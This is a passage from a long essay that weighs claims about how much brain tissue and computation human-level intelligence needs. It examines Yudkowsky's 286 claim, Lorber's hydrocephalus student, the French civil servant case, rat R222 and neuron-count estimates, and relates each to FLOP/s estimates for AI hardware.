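Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has suggested a far lower requirement. Byrnes quotes him as saying that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982, though perhaps with worse fine motor control. Yudkowsky also said he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers could do it on a 1995 home computer after a hundred or a thousand years of work. Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim.

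One objection is that a 286 processor is too slow to process vision. Finding edges in a small black-and-white image of 320 by 240 pixels might take nine multiplications and nine additions per pixel. If each multiplication and addition pair takes about 20 clock cycles, one image takes about 14 million cycles. A 286 running at 12.5 million cycles per second would need 1.1 seconds per image, which is too slow for catching a ball.

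A careful programmer could avoid some of this work. Checking one pixel in sixteen cuts the time to about 0.07 seconds, and once the program has found the ball, it can ignore most of the next image. People also see sharply only in a small area at the centre of their vision. The objection makes it doubtful that a 286 could match human sight, but it is weaker when applied to a mind that communicates by text.

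The memory objection is harder to answer. A 286 can address at most 16 MB, about as much as sixteen books of plain text. That space must hold the program and all its knowledge of language and the world. Byrnes doubts that this is enough, and thinks the processor is too slow to make up for missing knowledge by deriving it again each time. He originally estimated that a brain stores about 600 times as much as a 286 can address. There is no proof that a mind can't fit in 16 MB, but there is also no reason to believe that one can.

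Yudkowsky gives a more general reason for ignoring the brain's computation in a published conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). He argues that nobody would predict a computer's power consumption from a human's, because we know in detail how both use energy. He expects that if we knew as much about how both think, predicting an AI's computation from the brain's would look equally misguided. This is a reason to distrust all estimates based on the brain, including low ones, and it isn't evidence that a 286 would be enough.

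### The share of the brain that reasons

Another argument for a lower requirement is that much of the brain handles the senses and movement, and a machine that only reasons could do without those parts. *Are big brains for processing sensory input?* supports this by comparing people with blue whales and elephants, which have larger brains but are less intelligent. The post argues that the extra tissue can't be there for fine movement, since a whale has almost no limbs, or for protection against injury, since a thicker skull would take fewer resources. It concludes that large animals use the tissue to process more sensory information, and that reasoning takes much less than a whole brain.

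The evidence for this is poor. The post's main example was the elephant, whose giant cerebellum it attributed to an excellent sense of smell. A reader pointed out that the smell area isn't in the cerebellum, and the author admitted misreading "cerebrum". An elephant's cortex also has far fewer neurons than ours, so its lower intelligence doesn't show that a large cortex mostly processes sensory input.

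Comparing blind and sighted people is a more direct but imperfect test. If vision took up capacity that reasoning could use, people born blind might reason better. Readers of the post mentioned reports of better hearing and working memory in blind people, but knew of no corresponding rise in IQ. The author replied that the visual areas probably switch to other senses, leaving reasoning unchanged. If so, we can't use the comparison to work out how much tissue reasoning requires.

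Removing the sensory areas might also remove part of what reasoning uses. One reader cited a 2021 study by John Protzko and Roberto Colom of people with brain injuries, which seemed to find no single region that is a bottleneck for intelligence. If general intelligence is spread across the cortex, it may be impossible to separate a reasoning part and discard the rest.

Even if the separation were possible, it would lower the requirement only tenfold, from 10^14 to 10^13 FLOP/s, based on Byrnes's rough figure of a tenth of the cortex for language and abstract concepts. That reduction is much smaller than the uncertainty in the FLOP needed per spike.

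The larger possibility is that the tissue we use for abstract work is badly suited to it. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes an imaginary child whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it performs a couple of operations per second. People may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, using a brain that evolved for other things.

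Paul Christiano observed in 2018 that a chess program can play far better than any human with "a brain very much smaller than an insect brain". Byrnes checked this roughly and found it plausible, since such a program has perhaps 50 million parameters at most and a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thought that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knew how much better.

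## Lorber's mathematics student with "virtually no brain"

In December 1980 the journal *Science* published an article about a university student with a high IQ and, according to John Lorber, who had scanned him, "virtually no brain". If this was true, human-level intelligence might need only a small fraction of the neurons in a normal brain. Lorber was a paediatrician in Sheffield, England, who worked with people who had hydrocephalus, a condition in which excess fluid swells the ventricles, the connected cavities inside the brain. The swollen ventricles press the surrounding tissue against the skull.

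### Lewin's article

Lewin (1980), in *Is Your Brain Really Necessary?*, described the case largely in Lorber's words. The student had an IQ of 126, a first-class degree in mathematics and a normal social life. His physician noticed that his head was slightly large and referred him to Lorber out of interest. Normally about 4.5 cm of tissue separates the ventricles from the surface of the brain. In the student's scan, Lorber saw a layer "measuring a millimeter or so", and fluid filled most of the skull. He couldn't say whether the brain weighed 50 g or 150 g, but he was sure it weighed far less than the normal 1.5 kg.

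Lorber had scanned hundreds of people with hydrocephalus, and Lewin described four groups. The ventricles were barely enlarged in the mildest group, and filled 50 to 70% of the skull in the second, 70 to 90% in the third and 95% in the most severe. Many people in this last group, which made up just under 10% of the sample, were severely disabled, but half of the group had IQs above 100.

Patrick Wall, a professor of anatomy at University College London, told Lewin that the medical literature contained scores of similar stories, and that Lorber's contribution was to scan people systematically. Some of the old stories can't be literally true. A review of such cases by Nahm, Rousseau and Greyson (2017), *Discrepancy Between Cerebral Structure and Cognitive Functioning*, includes an 1823 report of a ten-year-old boy who seemed mentally unimpaired until he died, although the autopsy found "no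 trace of a brain". The boy must have had at least a brainstem, because he couldn't have breathed without one.

Lorber thought the brain must have a lot of spare capacity, and that its deep structures, which hydrocephalus damages less, might have allowed these people to live normally. He told Lewin that the question in the article's title was only half serious, adding, "You have to be dramatic in order to make people listen."

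### Forsdyke and Watts

The biochemist Donald Forsdyke went much further. In *Long-term memory* (2014) and *Wittgenstein's Certainty is Uncertain* (2015), he argued that if people with 5% of the usual brain tissue can have normal or high intelligence, then neither intelligence nor memory depends on how much tissue a person has. He accepted that brains have some spare capacity and can reorganise after an injury. But he argued that these explanations must fail if a brain shrinks far enough, and he thought 5% would require "unimaginable levels" of both spare capacity and reorganisation. He therefore took seriously the idea that people store long-term memories in some unknown subatomic form, or even outside the body, with the brain acting like a computer connected to cloud storage. In 2014 he still said he would bet on storage inside the brain.

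Peter Watts, a science-fiction writer and former biologist, looked for an explanation within ordinary biology. In *No Brainer* (2015), he reasoned that if a small remnant of a brain can do the work of a whole one, then the right kind of stress can make brain tissue more effective "by literal orders of magnitude", and a whole brain under the same stress might be extraordinary. He suggested that the mechanism might be "small-world" networks, in which neurons form tight clusters with only a few long connections between them. But he noted that healthy brains presumably have the same kind of network, which is a problem for this explanation.

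A forecaster who sets aside both the cloud storage and the superhuman brains could still assume that 5% of the tissue means 5% of the neurons, and conclude that a good mathematician can manage with about 0.8 billion cortical neurons instead of 16 billion.

### What Lorber published later

Nahm and colleagues cite three publications by Lorber: a 1978 item in a medical journal, a 1983 chapter in a German book and a three-page article, Jackson and Lorber (1984), *Brain and Ventricular Volume in Hydrocephalus*. Critics are therefore not quite right when they say, as they often do, that he never published his findings in a scientific journal. The anonymous science blogger Neuroskeptic makes this claim in *"Is Your Brain Really Necessary?", Revisited* (2015), and the essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence*, cites a lack of any published data as a reason for suspicion. The 1983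 and 1984 publications differ from Lewin's account in important ways.

| | Lewin's article | Lorber's later work, as Nahm and colleagues report it |
|---|---|---|
| Student's IQ | 126 | 130 overall and 140 verbal, at age 25 |
| Why he saw a doctor | Not stated; his physician noticed a slightly large head | Problems with hormonal development, at age 20 |
| How much brain he had | A layer about 1 mm thick, weighing 50 or 150 g | 56% of normal volume |
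| Most severe group | Just under 10% of the sample, with 95% fluid | 16 of 687 people, with over 90% fluid |
| IQs in that group | Half above 100 | Half at 100 or more |

The group sizes are hard to reconcile. A cut-off of 90% fluid should produce a larger group than one of 95%, but 16 out of 687 is only about 2%. Forsdyke gives 60 people out of 600, or 10%, which roughly matches Lewin's percentage.

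The Society for Psychical Research funded the review by Nahm and colleagues, who are more willing than most scientists to doubt that the brain fully explains the mind. This is a reason to be cautious about their conclusions, but a weaker reason to doubt their figure of 56%, because that figure makes the student's case much less mysterious.

Lorber's later work also answers some of the complaints about the IQ score. Gwern objected that nobody knew which test the student had taken. According to Nahm and colleagues, Lorber used the standard Wechsler tests, including the adult version for adults who agreed to be retested. But he published details mainly about his most remarkable patients, so nobody can check the results for the whole series.

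### Why the student had a scan

The anthropologist John Hawks, in *Ninety percent of your brain is (not) useless* (2007), didn't believe the referral story as told, because neurologists don't usually scan a student's brain just because he "wears a large hat". He guessed that the student had a medical problem that the story left out.

Hawks was right. The student had sought advice about his hormonal development, and hormone deficiency is occasionally the only sign of long-standing hydrocephalus. He also had occasional seizures from the age of 23. Family photographs suggested that he had had hydrocephalus since early childhood, though nobody had diagnosed or treated it. The condition had therefore affected his health, though none of this casts doubt on his degree or IQ.

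### How thin the layer was

Hawks also doubted the one-millimetre measurement. Medical CT scanners of the 1970s could barely distinguish anything that small, so "a millimeter or so" might mean only that the layer was close to the scanner's detection limit. One thin spot also doesn't show that the tissue was equally thin everywhere, and in the few scans of hydrocephalus Hawks had seen, the tissue was never uniformly thin. Experts had already told Lewin that such scans were difficult to interpret. Gwern adds that Lewin printed a pair of scans without saying that they were the student's.

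Lorber had previously misjudged how much brain tissue a patient was missing. In 1965 he reported a boy who appeared to have been born without cerebral hemispheres, yet was developing normally. Later it became clear that the boy must have had extreme hydrocephalus, which had pressed his hemispheres thin. After surgeons fitted a shunt, a tube that drains the fluid, his right hemisphere returned to full size. His development also turned out not to be normal, and his IQ was 66.

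The student's case is similarly odd because later studies apparently found no visual cortex, yet his sight was normal apart from an ordinary focusing error. Another part of his brain might have taken over its role, but it seems more likely that his visual cortex was there and the scans failed to show it.

Lorber's later measurement is the best reason to reject "virtually no brain". At 56% of 1.5 kg, the student's brain would have weighed about 840 g, between 6 and 17 times Lorber's earlier guesses. That weight also conflicts with the claim that fluid filled more than 90% of his skull. If 840 g of tissue, or roughly 0.8 litres, took up only a tenth of the space, his skull would have held about 8 litres, more than five times the normal amount. Lewin described his head as slightly large, so at least one of the figures must be badly wrong.

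Jackson and Lorber pointed out that their volumes included structures other than the cerebral hemispheres, so the hemispheres had probably shrunk proportionally more than the total. Azevedo and colleagues found that the cerebellum and other structures outside the cortex and its white matter make up 18% of a normal brain's mass, which allows a rough correction. If the 56% refers to the whole brain and those structures were full-sized, the student's cortex and white matter had about 46% of their normal volume, a severe reduction of about 54% but far less than 95%.

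Lorber's other striking patients also had more brain than their scans suggested. A five-year-old girl in the most severe group had an IQ of 123 and 61% of the normal brain volume. Six people with less extreme hydrocephalus had 70 to 90% of it.

### The claim that half had IQs above 100

The average IQ is 100 by definition, so about half of all people score higher. Hawks therefore found it implausible that half of the people with the most severe hydrocephalus did too, especially when "many" of them were severely disabled. He read the claim as implying that severe hydrocephalus *raises* the proportion of people with high IQs, which goes slightly too far because half is the normal proportion. But it would still be surprising if such a damaging condition left that proportion unchanged.

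A small sample could explain much of the surprise. If Lorber's later count is right, "half" means eight people out of 16, and the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters. The people he tested may also have been unrepresentative, because adults had to agree to be tested again, and those who were doing well may have been more willing or able to take part.

Hawks also complained that Lorber publicised people because they had escaped serious problems. He compared this to studying only the people who walk away from high-speed car crashes. If most of them had been thrown clear, someone might conclude that seat belts are dangerous.

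This is a good objection to claims about what usually happens in severe hydrocephalus, but a weaker one to Forsdyke's argument, because one real exception is enough to prove that high intelligence doesn't require a full-sized brain. Selection still matters to that argument because anyone who searches hundreds of imprecise scans for the person with the least brain tissue and the highest IQ will tend to find the scans that most underestimate how much brain there is.

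Lorber also followed 54 people who had extreme hydrocephalus as babies, with a layer of brain tissue no more than 10 mm thick. After surgeons fitted shunts, 21 of their brains came to look normal. One boy's layer was 3 mm thick when he was seven weeks old, and at ten he had an IQ of 135. These children's brains no longer looked unusual by the time they took IQ tests, so their scores aren't evidence of how well someone can think with a thin layer of tissue.

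### The case from Brazil

Forsdyke replied to Hawks that two independent teams had since confirmed Lorber's findings. One team described a French civil servant in *The Lancet* in 2007, but his IQ was 75. The other team's paper, *Revisiting hydrocephalus as a model to study brain resilience* (Oliveira, Pinto and colleagues, 2012), is a short review by neurosurgeons in São Paulo. It was also Watts's source for the idea about small-world networks.

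The review contained hardly any information about its supposed case. One figure showed three brains, one normal and two with enormous ventricles. According to the caption, one of the two belonged to a "normal man with impressive hydrocephalus" and the other to a man with severe mental and physical impairments. Oliveira and colleagues described both men's scans as their own unpublished data. They gave no IQ for the normal man and no details of his life, so even a genuine scan couldn't have confirmed that anyone had high intelligence with very little brain.

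According to Gwern, a reader named Ondřej Havlíček first noticed that the neurosurgeons had copied the scans, and he pointed it out on Neuroskeptic's blog. The journal investigated and, with the neurosurgeons' agreement, withdrew the review in July 2016. *Retraction* (2016), the journal's notice, says that the images came from outside the neurosurgeons' laboratories and that the neurosurgeons had failed to credit the source. Nahm and colleagues say that the normal man seems to have been the French civil servant, in which case Forsdyke's two confirming cases were the same person.

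By then the claim had spread. Forsdyke had reprinted the figure in both of his articles. Reville wrote in the *Irish Times* article *Maybe our brains aren't so important after all* that doctors in France and Brazil had confirmed Lorber's results. A medical case report published in December 2018 cited the review more than two years after its retraction.

The retraction also weakens one of the arguments against Forsdyke. Neuroskeptic had observed that, in the same figure, most of the grey matter seemed to be intact while much of the white matter was missing. These scans are now poor evidence for that pattern, because their origin and the patients' histories are in doubt. The pattern may well still hold for many people with hydrocephalus.

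### Forsdyke's other replies

Forsdyke didn't really address Hawks's doubts about the scanner, the statistics or the referral. On the difficulty of reading scans, he wrote that even non-experts could appreciate the picture from Brazil. He also quoted Lorber's assurance that he wouldn't have made the claim without evidence.

Forsdyke's argument that spare capacity must have a limit is better, and it is a fair response to anyone who thinks plasticity settles the matter. But its strength depends on how much tissue is missing. Losing 95% of the brain might well be too much for any known kind of reorganisation to overcome, but that is much less clear for a loss of 44% over a lifetime. Forsdyke also acknowledged that nobody knew how many neurons had survived, because nobody had examined the tissue of such a person after death.

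### Evolution and the missing geniuses

Gwern argues that the dramatic version of the story would be implausible even with better scans. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so if 5% of it were enough, evolution should have got rid of much of the rest. And if damage could make the remaining tissue twenty times as effective, the same change should occasionally happen by accident in an undamaged brain. In a reply to Watts's post, Gwern wrote that people with even twice the normal brain performance would be "as gods unto men", and asked where they were.

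The second argument is strong against Watts, whose explanation requires the tissue to have become more effective. The argument from energy is less decisive, because it suggests that the extra tissue does something useful but not that a high IQ depends on it. The tissue might help people move well, recover from injuries or learn quickly, and a student could get a mathematics degree even if all of these abilities were reduced.

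Gwern also suggests that a brain might need many neurons to learn but fewer to use what it has learned. Similarly, programmers can often remove most of a trained neural network with little loss of performance, but a network trained at that smaller size from the start usually learns less well. This could help explain why an adult copes with losing tissue, but it fits the student less well, because if he had hydrocephalus from early childhood, he did most of his learning with the reduced brain.

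### Better-documented cases since 1980

Modern MRI scanners can measure brain tissue much more accurately than Lorber's equipment could. As of 2026, though, nobody seems to have published a case of someone with an above-average IQ whose brain was measured in detail and found to be as reduced as the student's was supposed to be.

The closest case to Lorber's student is a 44-year-old woman with very severe hydrocephalus, whom the neurologist Joseph Masdeu and colleagues described in 2009. She worked as an administrator for a government agency, spoke seven languages and had an IQ of 98, almost exactly average. Nahm and colleagues also mention a man in Leipzig who was found to have hydrocephalus when he complained of headaches. A neurologist there said he had "almost no brain", but the account includes no IQ score.

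A brain scan can apparently look alarming even when the loss of tissue is fairly modest. Alders, Minuzzi and colleagues (2018), in *Volumetric MRI Analysis of a Case of Severe Ventriculomegaly*, measured the brain of a 60-year-old Canadian man with an IQ of 79. His ventricles were almost 46 times the normal size and filled 52% of his skull. He had 432 ml of grey matter and 334 ml of white matter, compared with averages of 600 ml and 453 ml in four healthy men. He therefore had nearly three-quarters of the usual amount of tissue, although the comparison is rough because the researchers outlined his tissue by hand and used software for the other men.

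Large ventricles alone don't rule out a high IQ. Darie, Pitteri and colleagues, in *Abstracts from Hydrocephalus 2023*, reported on 30 adults in London with long-standing enlarged ventricles. Ten had above-average verbal IQs, eight had above-average non-verbal scores, and only two were unemployed. Ventricle size had no significant correlation with IQ, though a moderate correlation could easily go undetected in a group of 30. Three of the seven people with the highest IQs were slow at processing information and had trouble with executive functions such as planning and self-control.

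This supports Lorber's more modest claim that doctors shouldn't assume someone with large ventricles will have a low IQ. But the London group's ventricles were on average about half as wide as the inside of the skull, which is far from filling 95% of it.

### If everything Lewin reported were true

Suppose the student had an IQ of 126 and a layer of brain tissue 1 mm thick. If the inside of his skull was roughly a sphere holding 1.5 litres, the layer's volume would be about 63 ml. A normal cortex is about 420 to 520 ml, based on its usual thickness and area. Even if the layer was all cortex, with no white matter, he would have had about an eighth of the normal amount.

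At normal density, that much cortex contains about 2 billion neurons. The pressure might have packed them more tightly, but he would have needed seven or eight times the normal density to keep the usual 16 billion. He would almost certainly have had far fewer neurons than other people, and the premise that human-level intelligence needs about as many neurons as a typical human cortex has would be false, at least for IQ tests and university mathematics.

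Lorber's later measurement would have much weaker implications. With 46% of the normal volume, the student would have had about 7.5 billion cortical neurons at normal density, and possibly nearly all of the normal 16 billion if the tissue was compressed rather than lost.

If the computation needed is proportional to the number of neurons, the 1 mm layer would reduce Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s to roughly 1.3 × 10^14, and the later measurement would reduce it to no less than about 5 × 10^14. The larger reduction is only a factor of eight, while Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the FLOP needed per spike differ by a factor of 100.

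## The French civil servant and what hydrocephalus does to brain tissue

In *Brain of a white-collar worker*, a short case report in *The Lancet*, doctors in Marseille described a 44-year-old civil servant who was married with two children (Feuillet, Dufour and Pelletier, 2007). His scans looked about as extreme as Lorber had claimed for his mathematics student, but his IQ was 75.

When the civil servant was six months old, doctors fitted a shunt to treat hydrocephalus of unknown cause. At 14 he had trouble with his balance and one leg. *Brain Size Doesn't Always Matter* (Hitti, 2007) says the trouble cleared up after doctors revised the shunt, but New Scientist's *Man with tiny brain shocks doctors* and Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* say doctors removed the shunt when he was 14. Thirty years later he went to hospital because his left leg had been slightly weak for two weeks. Doctors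 learned of his history and ordered CT and MRI scans. The scans showed that his lateral ventricles, the cavities inside the two hemispheres, filled most of his skull and left little more than a thin sheet of tissue around them. His leg recovered after surgeons fitted a new shunt, but his IQ and the size of his brain stayed the same.

### His IQ and his missing tissue

The civil servant's overall IQ was 75. His verbal IQ was 84, and his performance IQ, which covers non-verbal tasks, was 70. Some retellings, including one on the entertainment site We Got This Covered, give the verbal score as his IQ. About one person in seven scores 84 or lower, but only about one in 20 scores 75 or lower.

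The neurologist Steven Novella writes in *Man Living with 10% of His Brain?* (2016) that someone with an IQ of 75 can usually marry and hold a job, but may be unable to count out change and will struggle with anything beyond the simplest training. This description may understate the abilities of the civil servant, who had a verbal IQ of 84 and a government post. Gwern suspects that the post demanded very little, but no published source describes what the man did at work. Nobody knows what his IQ would have been without hydrocephalus.

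Novella was responding to a July 2016 news story that said the man lived without 90% of his brain. Nobody had measured how much was missing. Feuillet told New Scientist that the team hadn't used software to work out the volume, and that by eye it looked like "more than a 50 to 75 per cent reduction".

Novella thinks even that gives the wrong impression, because most of the brain was still there, pressed into a rim against the skull. *The necessity of the brain*, a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, had similarly suggested when the case came out that the important areas were "smeared" around the inside of the skull rather than missing. Novella once saw a patient whose slow-growing tumour had squashed the brain into the back half of the skull. The brain expanded to fill the space again within a week of surgeons removing the tumour.

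The civil servant's brain did not expand like that after his new shunt, which counts somewhat against the idea that almost no brain tissue was missing. But his brain had grown around the fluid since infancy, so it may have had no earlier shape to return to.

### How fluid thins the brain

The brain makes about half a litre of fluid a day, which normally flows through the ventricles, out around the brain and spinal cord, and into the blood. If something blocks its path, the fluid collects in the ventricles and they swell. A baby's head can grow to make room because the skull bones haven't fused. An adult's skull can't expand, so a sudden blockage quickly raises the pressure and can kill.

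The white matter is damaged first because it lies next to the ventricles. As the ventricles swell, they stretch its fibres and squeeze its small blood vessels, which reduces its oxygen supply. *Structural networking of the developing brain*, a 2023 review, describes how this harms the cells that make myelin, the fatty insulation around the fibres, and how the white matter gradually breaks down. The damage can occur even in people with mild hydrocephalus and no symptoms.

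*Oral antioxidant therapy for juvenile rats with kaolin-induced hydrocephalus* suggests that hydrocephalus damages white matter before it damages neurons in the cortex. Researchers injected young rats with kaolin, a clay that blocks the flow of fluid. The corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres, became 22% thinner in the middle and 32% thinner towards the sides. Cortical neurons showed no obvious damage unless the white matter beside them had disappeared completely. The surviving fibres seemed to keep their insulation.

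The cortex is the brain's outer layer, so the expanding ventricles push it outwards. If the skull grows too, the cortex stretches over a larger area and gets thinner. A cortex half as thick as normal but covering twice the area contains the same amount of tissue, so thickness on a scan is by itself a poor measure of how much cortex a person has.

The harm depends heavily on how quickly hydrocephalus develops. Max Muenke, a paediatric brain specialist, told New Scientist that when the change takes decades, other parts of the brain can take over from the part being pushed aside. Animals with a sudden blockage do much worse. In *The relationship between ventricular dilatation, neuropathological and neurobehavioural changes in hydrocephalic rats*, three-week-old rats injected with kaolin ate less, moved less and walked unsteadily, and they never caught up with healthy rats in weight.

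### Volume, mass and neurons

People who argue about these cases often confuse loss of tissue volume, loss of mass and loss of neurons.

Lost brain volume is the easiest effect of hydrocephalus to measure, and much of the apparent loss can be reversed. Rubin, Hochwald and colleagues (1975), in *Reconstitution of the cerebral cortical mantle in shunt-corrected hydrocephalus*, fitted shunts to adult cats with severe hydrocephalus. The ventricles quickly returned to normal size and the thinned wall of the brain thickened again. Adult cats can't grow a new cortex, so much of the tissue must have survived in the thinned wall. Many of the earlier microscopic abnormalities remained, though. In *Improvement of cortical morphology in infantile hydrocephalic animals after ventriculoperitoneal shunt placement*, young animals' ventricles shrank to normal within three days of surgery, but in about half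 the animals the brain wall later measured only 50 to 80% of normal thickness.

If a careful measurement shows that someone with hydrocephalus has lost half their brain volume, they have lost roughly half the mass too. Brain tissue is mostly water, which hardly compresses, so pressure can easily change its shape but can't shrink it much unless something leaves, whether that is fluid, blood, myelin, fibres or cells. This weakens Gwern's point that people with hydrocephalus who function well may have less brain volume without having less brain mass. The lost mass may still have been mostly white matter, which contains few neurons.

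The hardware argument depends on the number of neurons, and nobody appears to have counted them in a person with long-standing hydrocephalus. Neuroskeptic looked in 2015 for a detailed post-mortem study of such a brain and found none. A method does exist. *Untreated Patients Dying With AIDS Have Loss of Neocortical Neurons* describes how researchers estimated neuron numbers after death by sampling small pieces from every lobe. *Minocycline inhibits glial proliferation in the H-Tx rat model of congenital hydrocephalus* describes a similarly careful count in rats with hydrocephalus, but of glia.

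There is plenty of evidence that hydrocephalus damages neurons. In biopsies from 17 people with hydrocephalus, aged ten days to 21 years, the neurons were swollen and some synapses were degenerating. For *Cytological and cytoarchitectural changes in the feline cerebral cortex*, Wright and McAllister (1990) injected kittens with kaolin at 4 to 11 days old to cause hydrocephalus, then examined three areas of their cortex about three weeks later. In the worst cases, they saw a "considerable decrease in neurons" in two of the areas, including the primary visual cortex. The damage was greatest at the back of the brain and in the deeper layers.

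This is the best evidence against the view that the neurons all survive, but Wright and McAllister judged the decrease by eye instead of counting neurons. A slice through stretched cortex will also contain fewer neurons even if the total hasn't changed. In *Progressive loss of glutamic acid decarboxylase, parvalbumin, and calbindin D28K immunoreactive neurons*, Tashiro, Chakrabortty and colleagues stained the cortex of adult rats for three proteins found in certain neurons and saw fewer and fewer stained cells as the hydrocephalus went on. Some of the neurons that no longer stained may have died, but others may only have stopped making the protein.

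Researchers could also be missing damage. *Identification of key molecular biomarkers involved in reactive and neurodegenerative processes* says that injury to neurons in the cortex is hard to see with an ordinary microscope, which may be why people have considered it negligible.

Even if the civil servant had kept all his neurons, they may have had fewer connections. *Dendritic and Synaptic Degeneration in Pyramidal Neurons of the Sensorimotor Cortex* reports that newborn mice with hydrocephalus had many dying neurons, and that the surviving neurons had very short dendrites with few branches. Cell bodies take up only a small part of grey matter, and most of the rest is dendrites, fibres and synapses. Fitting the usual number of neurons into much less space would therefore probably leave each one with fewer connections. Because Carlsmith's estimate depends on synapses, a person could keep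 all 16 billion cortical neurons and still have a brain that takes much less computation to match.

### Rat R222

One rat shows how misleading a thin cortex can be. *Life without a brain* (Ferris, Cai and colleagues, 2019) describes R222, a rat with extreme hydrocephalus discovered during scans of a group of two-year-old rats, roughly equivalent in age to 70-year-old people. R222 weighed about as much as the others and looked healthy.

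Its brain, including the fluid, was about twice the normal size. The visual and auditory areas of the cortex had thinned to a ribbon, and the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, was squashed and out of place. The front of the cortex, the cerebellum and the brainstem were still recognisable. Yet Ferris and colleagues found that the total volume of the cortex was only 7% below that of other rats the same age. They stained slices of the brain, and their methods include an antibody to NeuN, the marker Azevedo and colleagues used, but they didn't report a neuron count.

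Ferris and colleagues tested R222 in a maze made of a round platform with 18 holes, one of which led to a hidden box. It found the box about as quickly and directly as the other rats, though it explored oddly and spent much of the time resting in one spot. It balanced normally on a narrow beam and a rotating rod. When they put it in a box with two objects, it huddled in a corner and examined neither, while the other rats explored both. The researchers thought this might be anxiety.

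They also scanned R222 under light anaesthesia to see which brain areas responded to touch and light. A shock to the right hind paw activated roughly the usual part of the cortex. A flashing light produced no response in the remaining visual cortex, but activated the front of the cortex and the brainstem. So Muenke's and Novella's explanations may each be partly right. Some areas may keep their usual functions despite being stretched or displaced, while other functions may move to different parts of the brain.

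Ferris and colleagues acknowledge that a caged rat with unlimited food and water faces no threats and no competition. Gwern goes further and predicts that small deficits on simple tests would add up to large ones on complicated, unfamiliar tasks. He also objects to a broader claim in the paper, that rats can mate and reproduce after losing their cortex soon after birth. In one of the two studies cited for this claim, he found that the females only had to hold still in a mating posture. In the other, the males were less fertile than normal and the researchers had to stimulate them by hand.

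The objection is fair, but it applies more strongly to the claim about rats without a cortex than to R222, which kept nearly all of its cortical volume. If R222 also kept most of its neurons, there is little to explain.

Other rats have done less well. *Memory deficits in Sprague Dawley rats with spontaneous ventriculomegaly* describes animals whose ventricles also enlarged naturally. They looked and moved normally but made worse decisions in memory tasks. The rat most like R222, described in *Sleep Disturbance and Severe Hydrocephalus in a Normally Behaving Wistar Rat*, walked along a beam normally although its cerebrum was 2.1 times the average volume. The researchers couldn't explain how a brain that size fitted inside a normal-sized skull, so the measurement may not be reliable.

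### How many neurons could remain

If fluid fills half of a 1.5-litre skull, 750 ml of tissue remains. The cerebellum and the other structures outside the cortex and its white matter normally take up about 270 ml, so if they are intact, the cortex and white matter have 480 ml left. Normally those two take up about 1,230 ml, of which the cortex, with its 16 billion neurons, makes up perhaps 470 ml.

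| What happened to the cortex | Cortical neurons left |
|---|---|
| It shrank in the same proportion as the white matter | 6 billion |
| 80% of it survived, but a fifth of the neurons in that part died | 10 billion |
| 80% of it survived, with neurons at normal density | 13 billion |
| All the neurons survived, packed more tightly | 16 billion |

If most of the grey matter survives, a person whose skull is half full of fluid probably has 10 to 16 billion cortical neurons. In the two middle rows, only about 100 ml is left for white matter, a seventh of the normal amount. Nobody knows whether a brain could work well with so little. Neuroskeptic considers this the main puzzle in such cases, and wonders whether the remaining fibres are packed more closely than usual.

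The same calculation can check estimates of the civil servant's tissue loss. If half the tissue was missing, the low end of Feuillet's estimate, the table applies. A loss of 75% would leave only 375 ml, or about 105 ml after subtracting the cerebellum and other structures. Even if all of that were cortex, at normal density it would hold fewer than 4 billion neurons. Novella's view that the brain was "mostly all still there" is incompatible with a 75% loss, so either Feuillet misjudged the scan by eye or the man had lost a lot of grey matter. A loss of 90% would leave 150 ml, which is too little for a normal cerebellum and brainstem plus the sheet of cortex that the scans showed.

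If computation is proportional to the number of neurons, having 10 billion neurons would lower Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s to about 6 × 10^14, and having 4 billion would lower it to about 2.5 × 10^14. But the man's IQ was 75, so his case doesn't show that either amount is enough for human-level intelligence.

### How groups of people with hydrocephalus do

The results for treated children vary widely. *The long-term outcome of children with VP shunt and hydrocephalus*, a 2025 study from Munich, includes questionnaires about 30 children with shunts. Eleven had developed normally for their age, five had learning disabilities, and 14 had delayed development or cognitive impairment. Thirteen attended regular schools and 16 attended special schools. A third used wheelchairs.

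These problems can come from bleeding in the brain as well as from fluid. Nearly half of the Munich children had developed hydrocephalus after such bleeding. *Exploring and translating novel approaches targeting the choroid plexus*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which doctors washed the blood out of babies' ventricles. Ten years later, fewer of those children had died or had severe cognitive disability, although the treatment hadn't significantly reduced the need for shunts. This suggests that clearing the blood helped the brain in some way other than preventing hydrocephalus.

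Enlarged ventricles also don't always require surgery. *Asymptomatic ventriculomegaly in myelomeningocele*, published in 2025, compares two groups of people with a severe form of spina bifida that often causes hydrocephalus. In the Chicago area, doctors tolerated enlarged ventricles that caused no symptoms, and 55% of the 41 people studied had shunts. In the comparison group, 41 people from Houston and Toronto matched by age, sex, race and the position of the spinal defect, 83% had shunts. The Chicago group scored higher on several tests, including calculation, reading single words and reasoning with quantities. People weren't assigned to a city at random, so other differences in care may explain some of the gap, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that enlarged ventricles inevitably lower intelligence.

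Milder hydrocephalus may have no measurable effect on IQ. *Alterations in Cortical Thickness and White Matter Integrity* compares 15 children with mild to moderate hydrocephalus to 20 healthy children. The children with hydrocephalus had an average IQ of 93, and averaged 91 on the verbal score and 96 on the performance score. The healthy children averaged 88 on the verbal score and 93 on the performance score, but neither difference was statistically significant. Parts of the cortex in the left temporal and frontal lobes were thinner in the hydrocephalus group, and the corpus callosum showed signs of damage.

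Adults who have had enlarged ventricles for decades are harder to study as a group, because many see a doctor only when they develop symptoms. *Surgical Treatment of Long-Standing Overt Ventriculomegaly in Adults (LOVA)* lists below-normal IQ among the common symptoms, along with headaches, dementia, trouble walking and incontinence. The London adults described in *Abstracts from Hydrocephalus 2023* did much better.

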